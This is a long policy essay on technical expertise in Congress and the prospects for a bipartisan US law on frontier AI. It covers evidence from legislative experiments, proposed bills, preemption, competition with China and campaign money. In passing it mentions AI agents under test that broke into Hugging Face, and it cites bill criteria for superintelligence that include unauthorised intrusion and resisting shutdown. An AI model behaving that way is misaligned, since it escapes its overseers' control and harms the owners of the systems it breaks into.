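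Germany's consensus rule might be more useful in the US Congress than in the Bundestag. A German government can usually pass a bill without the opposition, while most contested bills in the Senate need votes from both parties. Advice that both parties had commissioned could help them bargain. OTA's board already gave both parties a say, so the main things to borrow from Germany are its regular call for proposals from everyone and its practice of approving a whole programme at once.

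Contracting the work out to a university, as the Bundestag does, looks riskier. Congress could close the office by letting the contract lapse. American universities also depend heavily on federal research grants, so a host university might hesitate to publish findings that angered the administration.

POST's use of part-time academics would be easier to copy. GAO's technology team could hire AI researchers three days a week while they kept their university jobs, which might attract people who would never move to Washington full time. Public funding would reduce the conflict of interest, but GAO would still have to check whether a researcher also consulted for an AI company.

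Congress can also use European research without creating anything new. TAB publishes all its reports, usually with a short English version. Its study of AI agents will probably include a good deal about German and EU law that is of little use to Congress, but an explanation of how agents work and fail would be as relevant in Washington as in Berlin.

The Australian hearing is harder to reproduce. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because Australia's government had set up a task force to investigate the breaches and was considering new rules. A US Senate subcommittee whose members cannot agree on a bill has less leverage over a company.

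## Does expert advice change what legislators decide?

Germany's parliament has kept its technology office since 1990, but a legislature can pay for advice for decades without acting on it. Supporters of more technical expertise in Congress usually assume that it would improve members' decisions. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving information to randomly chosen politicians and comparing their choices with those of politicians who did not receive it.

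### The argument for in-house expertise

The argument rests on four premises.

1. Frontier AI needs oversight by legislators.
2. Legislators need technical judgement to oversee it well.
3. Outside sources of that judgement are often biased, or unavailable when legislators need them.
4. Legislators would use in-house advice, and it would improve their decisions.

If all four are true and the cost is reasonable, Congress should employ more technical experts of its own.

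The need for oversight is the easiest argument to defend because it doesn't depend on wanting strict rules. Congress could require safety tests, override state AI laws or change nothing. Each is a legislative decision, and a member who thinks companies exaggerate the danger still has to vote on the bills.

Technical judgement matters more for some decisions than for others. A senator who doesn't know how much METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring could badly misread a witness's answer. But no test can settle how much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines, or who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. Those are political choices, though an expert can explain what each option would probably do.

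Legislators seem to allow for some of the bias in outside advice. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills. The information did not measurably increase support for the bills in any of the experiments. Three of the experiments are fairly weak tests because they used emails and measured support by counting supportive tweets, which very few legislators posted.

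In the other experiment, an advocate for veterans and a nonpartisan legislative staffer each met with different legislators face to face and gave them the same kind of information. The estimated effect on support was minus 1.2 percentage points for the advocate and plus 4.0 points for the staffer. Camp and his co-authors suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible, but the staffer's estimate had a standard error of 3.1 points, so chance could explain it.

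If legislators discount what lobbyists tell them, they get some protection from bias but may also ignore true and important facts. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, where a company is often the only source on its own unreleased models. An expert on the legislature's staff could help by checking the company's claims.

### Briefings in a state legislature

The best direct test of in-house advice is *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), a study conducted with a caucus of state legislators interested in veterans' affairs. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 veterans' bills. A caucus staffer then met the legislator privately and explained what problem each of those bills addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law.

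Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others, an increase of about two-thirds. The effect also seemed to spread to officemates. When Zelizer combined this experiment with a second one, a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points for the legislator who received it and by 3.5 points for an officemate who had not.

Zelizer held the meetings himself, according to his interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, but his enthusiasm could still have influenced them.

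One result suggests that he was doing more than promoting bills. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and legislators whose briefings covered that bill were 17 points less likely to vote for it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards. The sponsor also corrected the error after the briefings, so some legislators may have been reacting to a problem that no longer existed. Advice about AI models could go out of date in the same way.

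The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to agree with the bill's sponsor, with little effect on the rest. Zelizer concluded that better information could increase polarisation because it helps legislators match their positions to their existing views.

He also doubted that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a prominent issue. His subjects were part-time legislators with few staff, and the veterans' bills attracted little lobbying. Pausing AI development is now a prominent issue, so a briefing might change few minds about it. Briefings could probably have more influence on details such as which incidents a company must report, because fewer members have a settled view on them.

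### Mayors in Brazil

Mayors can act on advice more directly than legislators can, because they run a local government. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a national convention. They randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research that had found that reminder letters to taxpayers increased payment. About 38 per cent of those invited came.

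Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such letters. About 32 per cent of the uninvited group did, and attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Mayors who chose to attend might have been keener on the policy anyway, so the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. An invitation raised use by only about four points, which the researchers scaled up to allow for those who stayed away. The resulting 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

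In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up prize-draw tickets worth about $36 to see the results. They then moved their estimates towards the findings and showed no sign of resisting results that contradicted their views.

But they gave too little weight to the size of a study. One study had nearly 11 times as many participants as another, and they gave it only about 1.8 times the weight. An adviser could help with this, since AI companies also quote test results without explaining how much those results prove.

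These results are encouraging, but reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial. A rule requiring tests of frontier models would impose costs on powerful companies, and a senator who supported it would still need to persuade dozens of colleagues.

Politicians' interest in information also depends on the subject. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought. Interest in technical advice may depend on how it is offered. All 76 legislators in Zelizer's first experiment agreed to a meeting when he approached them. OTA, by contrast, mostly waited for requests, and few members of Congress ever used it. A new office might do better if its staff offered briefings before members asked.

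### When evidence contradicts politicians' views

Danish city councillors interpreted information much less accurately when it touched on a political dispute. A 2014 survey of 954 councillors included invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. Councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. The satisfaction rate was 84 per cent at one school and 75 per cent at the other, so there was only one right answer to which did better. A similar exercise used road maintenance.

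When the suppliers had neutral names such as "school A", about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures with one supplier labelled public and the other private. Among those with the strongest views on privatisation, an estimated 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly when the figures supported their views, and 38 to 61 per cent when the figures contradicted them.

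More evidence did not narrow the gap between the two camps. In a third exercise, on rehabilitation after injuries, the researchers gave some councillors one set of figures and others three or five, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five. A similar increase when the public provider did better was not statistically significant.

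Christensen and Moynihan tried another remedy, making people justify their answers. This reduced bias among voters with a strong interest in politics, but not among Danish politicians.

The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible, because the officials in Brazil were learning about policies not clearly tied to one side, while the labels in the Danish study reminded councillors of an old argument. AI risk may still be closer to the Brazilian case, since senators at the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026 did not divide neatly by party. If so, technical advice will probably do more good before the parties take opposing positions than afterwards.

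The Danish study also suggests that an adviser could show members the results of two safety tests before revealing which company ran each one or which policy the results favour. This seems more promising than adding another 50 pages to a report.

### No trials on AI risk

No published experiment seems to have measured how a briefing on AI risk affects legislators' decisions. Congressional staff can attend an annual AI boot camp at Stanford, according to Transformer, and senators have heard from researchers in private. But people who attend such events are probably more interested in AI to begin with, so their later votes would not show the effect of attending.

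A technology office could test the effect of its briefings by drawing lots to decide which members to brief first on a group of AI bills. It could then compare those members' questions, amendments and cosponsorships with those of members still waiting. With only one bill, reliably detecting an effect the size of Zelizer's would take about 1,000 legislators, nearly twice as many as Congress has, so the test would have to cover several bills, as his did. Members also talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

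### Why the expertise may need to be cross-party

The two parties already use different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) examines the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite. It covers committee reports since 1995, hearings since 2001 and 191,118 think-tank documents, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025).

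Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled committees, after allowing for differences between committees and years, according to a paper quoted in IFLScience's *Dramatic differences exist in how Republicans and Democrats use science when policymaking*. This figure doesn't measure influence, since a committee can cite a paper to support a decision it has already made. But it suggests that a report full of academic references might appeal more to Democrats.

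A follow-up study found that both sides had cited only 6.7 per cent of 191,244 papers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*. The share is low partly because the papers averaged 2.2 citations each, and both sides cannot have cited a paper that only one document mentions. Even so, an adviser can't assume that a Republican and a Democrat have read the same evidence.

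Legislators may also discount advice from the other party. Zelizer found a "partisan penalty" in the state legislature he studied. Members were less likely to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor was as close to them ideologically as a sponsor from their own party. He then had a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discuss bills drawn by lot. The discussions nearly eliminated the penalty.

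That result is less certain than the one on briefings, because the lottery chose whole bills, which left fewer comparisons. Legislators might also react differently to a technical report than to a bill. But the result is a good reason to let Republicans and Democrats question the same expert together, as the Insight Forums could have done if senators had been free to speak.

In Zelizer's study, briefings spread between officemates, who were often friends from neighbouring districts. An informed Democrat in Congress might therefore mostly influence other Democrats, which is another reason each party probably needs a few well-informed members whom its other members trust.

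Committee control also changes often. The change in January 2027 will be the sixth in the House since the start of 1995, and the last two majorities each lasted four years. If only the majority's staff understand frontier AI, a committee can lose most of its knowledge of the subject after one election, just as the new majority starts to revise or enforce its predecessor's laws.

### A shared office or experts for each party

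Congress could make its expertise cross-party by putting experts in a shared office that serves everyone or by giving each party its own technical staff.

A shared office can do expensive work once for both parties. If OpenAI released the logs of an incident, one team could spend months analysing them, and members of both parties would start from the same findings. The office could also keep its staff when the majority changed. But it must stay acceptable to both sides, so it may avoid conclusions that one of them dislikes, or give advice too late to help in a negotiation.

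A party's own expert can be more candid than a neutral office. If Senate Republicans wanted to know whether they could weaken a testing rule without making it useless, a neutral office could describe the options, but a Republican aide could also advise them in confidence on which concession to offer. Members may find unwelcome facts easier to accept from someone who shares their politics. But the aide may tell them what they want to hear, and each party may end up with its own version of the facts.

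Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent of OTA would now cost close to $100 million a year, according to Transformer. Hiring one technical specialist per party for each of ten committees, at about $200,000 per specialist, would cost $4 million. Those 20 people could prepare questions and check draft bills, but they couldn't produce major assessments.

Having both a shared office and party experts seems better than having either alone. The office could establish what happened and how reliable a test is, while the party experts could help members decide how to respond. The party experts could also check the office's work for mistakes or bias, which would give members a reason to trust the findings that both sides accept.

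### Is Congress short of will rather than knowledge?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute points out that Congress could make its support agencies as large as it liked but doesn't seem to want to. According to Transformer, few politicians argue for more staff because voters often assume that Congress already has too many. In Zelizer's first experiment, ten of the 16 bills never reached the House floor, mostly because of their cost, and extra cosponsors did not change that.

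Lack of will seriously limits what expert advice can change, but it can be hard to distinguish from lack of knowledge. Before Zelizer's briefings, legislators who did not support a bill might have seemed not to care about veterans, but some supported it once they understood it. Similarly, a member who can't tell a workable rule on AI testing from an unworkable one has good reason to avoid both. Expertise is therefore likely to improve bills and win over some undecided members, but unlikely to convert committed opponents.

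### What if the experts disagree?

Specialists disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. An office can explain where they disagree and which decisions depend on how likely a catastrophe is, but it cannot resolve the disagreement by hiring more specialists.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would help. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and one expert puts its annual probability at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent.

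| Policy | Annual cost | Share of the risk it removes | Expected annual benefit at 0.1% | Expected annual benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $50 million | One-tenth | $100 million | $10 billion |
| A pause in development | $20 billion | Half | $500 million | $50 billion |

Both experts should support incident reporting, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they should disagree about the pause. Senators could therefore pass the reporting rule without deciding which expert is right. Real estimates would be much less precise, and the experts would also argue about how much risk each policy removes.

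Zelizer thinks his briefings increased support because they reduced uncertainty, but an honest briefing on AI risk might increase uncertainty by showing a senator that tests are less reliable than they seemed. The senator might then put off a decision. That could be reasonable if better evidence were on its way, but delay is risky if models improve faster than the evidence does.

### Could somebody capture the office?

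An advisory office could come to serve the people it is supposed to assess. It could have the same conflicts of interest as the privately funded fellowships, and its staff might soften their findings to keep access to unreleased models.

Congress already gets much of its information from companies, so an imperfect advisory office could still be an improvement. But an office captured by industry would be worse than a lobbyist in one respect, because members know whom a lobbyist works for and can discount the advice, while they might accept the same claim from an office they believed to be neutral.

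Having both parties govern the office would not be enough to prevent this, because Republicans and Democrats can both be friendly to the same industry. The office would also need to publish its evidence, disclose its experts' financial interests and get reviews from people who disagree. Independent researchers could then challenge a weak report even if nobody in Congress noticed its flaws.

### Could Congress delegate the technical decisions?

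Another objection is that Congress doesn't need much expertise, because it can delegate. It has long left technical decisions on medicines and aircraft to federal agencies, whose specialists can change the details without waiting for a new law.

The obvious source of AI expertise for Congress is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI can recruit specialists and update its tests much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But its staff work for the president, whose administration can change their priorities or keep a finding from Congress.

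Congress would also have to write the law that gives CAISI its powers, and decide which developers the law covers, how much access testers get, and what happens when a model fails. It could not leave all of this vague, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic and political significance. Afterwards, committees would have to judge whether CAISI's tests were any good, which takes less expertise than running them but more than a generalist aide is likely to have.

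Congress could instead require companies to hire outside auditors, who could work inside a company for months and specialise more than a congressional office could. But an auditor who depends on a company for business has a reason to be lenient. Congress faced a similar problem in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would need rules on who may be an auditor and what auditors may see. The gaps in METR's six-day assessment of the Hugging Face incident show why access matters.

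Courts have some advantages over committees. They can order a company to hand over internal documents, and each side's lawyers can question the other's experts for hours. But judges and juries are usually generalists too, and they depend on someone bringing a case, normally after the harm. Congress would still have to choose between strict liability and a recklessness standard, which depends partly on a technical question: whether developers can predict and control what their agents do.

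## What stands in the way of bipartisan law on frontier AI?

Whether Congress relies on its own experts, an agency, auditors or the courts, it has to pass a law first. Most voters in both parties want the government to do more about AI, and members of both parties have written bills together. But members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether new rules would help China, and President Trump could veto whatever they agree on.

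### What voters in both parties want

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

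YouGov (2026) had asked about speed a few months earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

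| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | About 75% | About 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
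| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% |

The parties differed on speed by 5 points in YouGov's poll and by about 25 points in AP-NORC's. Voters may have divided over the summer as Trump argued against slowing down, but the two pollsters used different samples and wording, so the figures do not establish a trend. Annenberg asked its question twice, and the share of Republicans who answered "too little" rose from 53 per cent in the spring to 58 per cent in the summer. A rise of that size among about 500 people could be chance, but it gives no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation by July.

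Voters also want things that are hard to combine. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. A senator could therefore cite the poll for or against a testing law.

Americans agree less about who should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15 per cent wanted the states to, and a third were not sure. Yet 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026), probably because Republicans run the government. In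 the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI.

An NBC exit poll from the November election is weak evidence that voters were asking for rules on loss of control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same figures for data centres alone. The difference matters because people mostly oppose data centres for local reasons. In a survey described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28 per cent of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while only 13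 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

### The main proposals

Members have proposed very different laws in response to the same risk.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Enforcement | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers submit advanced AI to Energy Department testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day | No override | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
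| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Risk frameworks and incident reports, plus outside assessment of the largest developers | Emergency orders, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk | With two House committees |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Adds wider incident reporting, and audits when AI helps to build new models | No reported change | Overrides only weaker state laws | Obernolte has not agreed to it |
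| Senate Commerce Committee talks | Members of both parties | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | No consensus |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | New federal agency | No known override | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed attempt at a compromise. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports that it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released in June. The same six introduced the narrower bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By mid-November it had 11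 cosponsors from both parties.

A developer's duties under the bill would increase with its size. They would include model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and a framework for managing risks. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would regularly assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were good enough to reduce catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

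The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the company could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. The power would cover development and internal use of a model as well as its release, which matters because OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A single break-in would probably not count as an imminent catastrophic risk, though, so the duty to report incidents would have mattered more in that case.

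Sanders's bill goes much further, and its effect would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list three of the criteria: the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing systems arguably meet the first two. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. If a model only has to meet some of the criteria, the bill could ban models that companies already use. If it has to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by showing that its model fails one.

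Supporters of regulation also disagree among themselves. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press. People who want a halt may see the FRONTIER Act as permission to continue. The act's sponsors want the United States to remain the leader in AI, and they would have to give up that aim to support a halt.

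The companies don't agree either, even though several of their chief executives called for regulation in September. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. The sceptics feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself. When senators hear that "the industry wants regulation", it would help to ask which bill each company supports.

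### Should a federal law override state laws?

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused the most visible disagreement between the parties' negotiators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. A state that passed an AI law during those ten years would have lost access to a $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen and colleagues. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had opposed the measure.

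The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. By then a compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was certain to fail, so even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it. The episode showed that senators would not override state laws if they got little federal regulation in return, though it did not show that all 99 wanted the states to regulate AI.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium that September, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot override a state law by itself,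 so the president still needed Congress or the courts.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press. The list does not include loss of control over AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats could align their proposals with the framework, but he thought they might then struggle to convince constituents that a bill addressed all their concerns.

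Obernolte and Trahan tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a proposal that had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", according to Mollenkamp. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would leave states free to protect consumers and children. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November Trahan was preparing a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she might advance it without Obernolte.

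Suppose a federal law gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and California wanted reports within 24. The July bill would block California's shorter deadline, while Trahan's revision would let the state enforce it. The revision would override a longer state deadline, such as 96 hours, but a company that reported within 72 hours would meet that one anyway. Preemption under the revision would therefore give companies very little, and Obernolte would have less to offer Republicans who dislike new federal rules.

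Preemption has strained a partnership between two members who had agreed on a long, detailed bill, which is fairly strong evidence that the issue matters. But Trahan also wants to expand the duties on developers, so state laws may not be Obernolte's only objection.

Both sides of the preemption debate can find polls to support them. In a 2025 poll commissioned by Demand Progress, which campaigns against preemption, 56 per cent of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to block Republican efforts to stop states regulating AI. Supporters of preemption could cite Annenberg's finding that far more people want the federal government to lead than want the states to, but somebody who wants Congress to lead may still want to keep California's law until Congress passes a better one.

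An override that lasted a few years, as in the June draft, might be easier to accept than a permanent one. Companies would get a single set of rules while Congress learned whether they worked, and states could act again if Congress failed to renew those rules. But until then, states would be unable to respond to changes in the technology, which may be greater than those since 2023.

### Would new rules hand the lead to China?

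Many Republicans worry most that the United States will restrain its own companies while China does not. Trump has said that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". On this view, the leading country will gain military and economic advantages that are hard to reverse, so Americans would be less safe if their AI industry was safe but fell behind.

How much a law would reduce the American lead depends on what the law requires. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese companies and a new law adds six weeks of testing before each release. If a company can develop its next model while testers examine the last one, each release comes six weeks later than it otherwise would, so the lead falls to about seven and a half months and stays there. A one-year pause that China ignored would put American companies three months behind. A duty to report incidents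 would hardly affect the lead.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real lead precisely. The delay could also be longer if the law required tests before internal use, because developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. The calculation for a pause assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, an assumption Kokotajlo disputed at the "Rogue AI" hearing. Still, concern about China is a much better reason to oppose a long pause than to oppose testing or reporting.

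The argument about competing with China seems to influence voters less than politicians. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said competing with China was a highly important goal for the government, and far more said the same of human control. But a Senate bill needs some Republican votes, and Republican members answer mainly to Republican voters, who care more about leading in AI.

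An agreement with China could in theory remove the fear that the United States would slow down alone, but American voters are divided by party over international cooperation on AI. In a May 2026 poll, about six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026).

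Concern about China has also helped bring the parties together on chip exports. In November, both Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding export limits to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely. Tighter limits could slow Chinese developers, which would make safety rules at home less of a threat to the American lead.

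In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But the administration rejects safety rules because they might help China, so it has to explain why selling China advanced chips would not also help China.

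### Campaign money

The AI industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are early commitments, not totals for the election.

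The November results do not suggest that the money bought much support. Voters rejected industry-backed candidates, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, won a seat in the House. But it was a bad year for Republicans, so some candidates with industry support would have lost anyway.

Political spending may have more influence before a vote than during a campaign. A member who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising might never propose a strict rule, and election results would not reveal that decision. Preemption has also made more progress among negotiators than its popularity with Democratic voters suggests, though members can support it for reasons unrelated to donations. The evidence so far does not show how much political spending has changed the bills.

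Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups sent a letter asking Schumer and Jeffries not to let allies of the technology industry chair important committees. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups said chairs should support binding rules, oppose federal laws that would override stronger state protections, and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. The letter's organisers included Demand Progress and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

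The condition on donations would reduce an obvious conflict of interest. The condition on state laws would make a deal with Republicans harder, because it rules out the concession they want most. Read strictly, that condition would have counted against Trahan when she introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, although her bill would have given the federal government more power over frontier developers than it has ever had. Neither leader had responded when Bolden's article appeared.

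### Trump's opposition and the voluntary accord

Trump prefers what he has called "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press. It also left open the possibility of future regulation. In June Trump had signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

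The accord could make a law either harder or easier to pass. Opponents can say that the companies have already agreed to audits, so Congress should wait and see how well they work. But a company that has hired an outside auditor has less reason to fight a law requiring one. The FRONTIER Act would add licensing of the outside assessors and legal duties that a company could not drop at will. If a signatory breaks its promises in 2027, supporters of a law will have a strong example to cite.

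Trump could veto a bill that imposed such duties. Assuming full attendance, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, a quarter of the Republican senators. Ending debate in the Senate would need only four Republicans, so a bill could get past a filibuster and still easily fail to survive a veto.

Trump would not necessarily veto a bill. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, so he might want to sign an AI bill, particularly if it overrode state laws. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill he finds hard to reject. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him. However, he was about to leave office then, and the defence bill had wide Republican support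 and contained no AI rules.

The president also matters after a bill becomes law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would do so through emergency orders. Trump's appointee would hold that power until January 2029. Democrats who doubt that the appointee would use it have a good reason to protect state laws, which do not depend on the president.

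### The case against new federal rules

Not all opponents of new rules think AI is safe. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Moran has also written that "we need AI to flourish" and that policymaking should be "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

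One reason for caution about regulating AI is that rules could delay its benefits. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16 per cent expected a negative one. If a rule delayed an effective treatment by a year, some patients would die waiting for it. They would be harder to identify than the victims of an AI accident, so politicians might give them too little weight.

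Opponents also doubt that Congress can write good rules for something that changes so quickly. A law passed in 2025 might have set limits based on METR's time horizons, and a year later METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies would then have been paying to comply with a rule that no longer measured the danger. Congress finds it hard to repeal laws, especially if an agency and an auditing industry have grown up around them. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because developers would write their own frameworks, but outside organisations would still need a standard to judge them by.

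Some conservatives worry about government power as much as about AI. An official who can order a company to stop using a model might use that power against companies whose politics the administration dislikes. Court review would help, but a company could lose weeks of work before a judge ruled. This should concern Democrats too, since Trump's Commerce Secretary would be the first to hold the power.

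Regulation can also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a new company cannot. To avoid this, Obernolte would apply the FRONTIER Act to "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That would spare small companies for now, though Congress would have to revise the size limits as the cost of building powerful models changed.

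Others do not believe the most alarming forecasts. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, was wrong, and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. A member with this view might still support rules on cyberattacks, which have already happened, so a bill's sponsors do not have to persuade everyone about extinction.

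### What the November election changed

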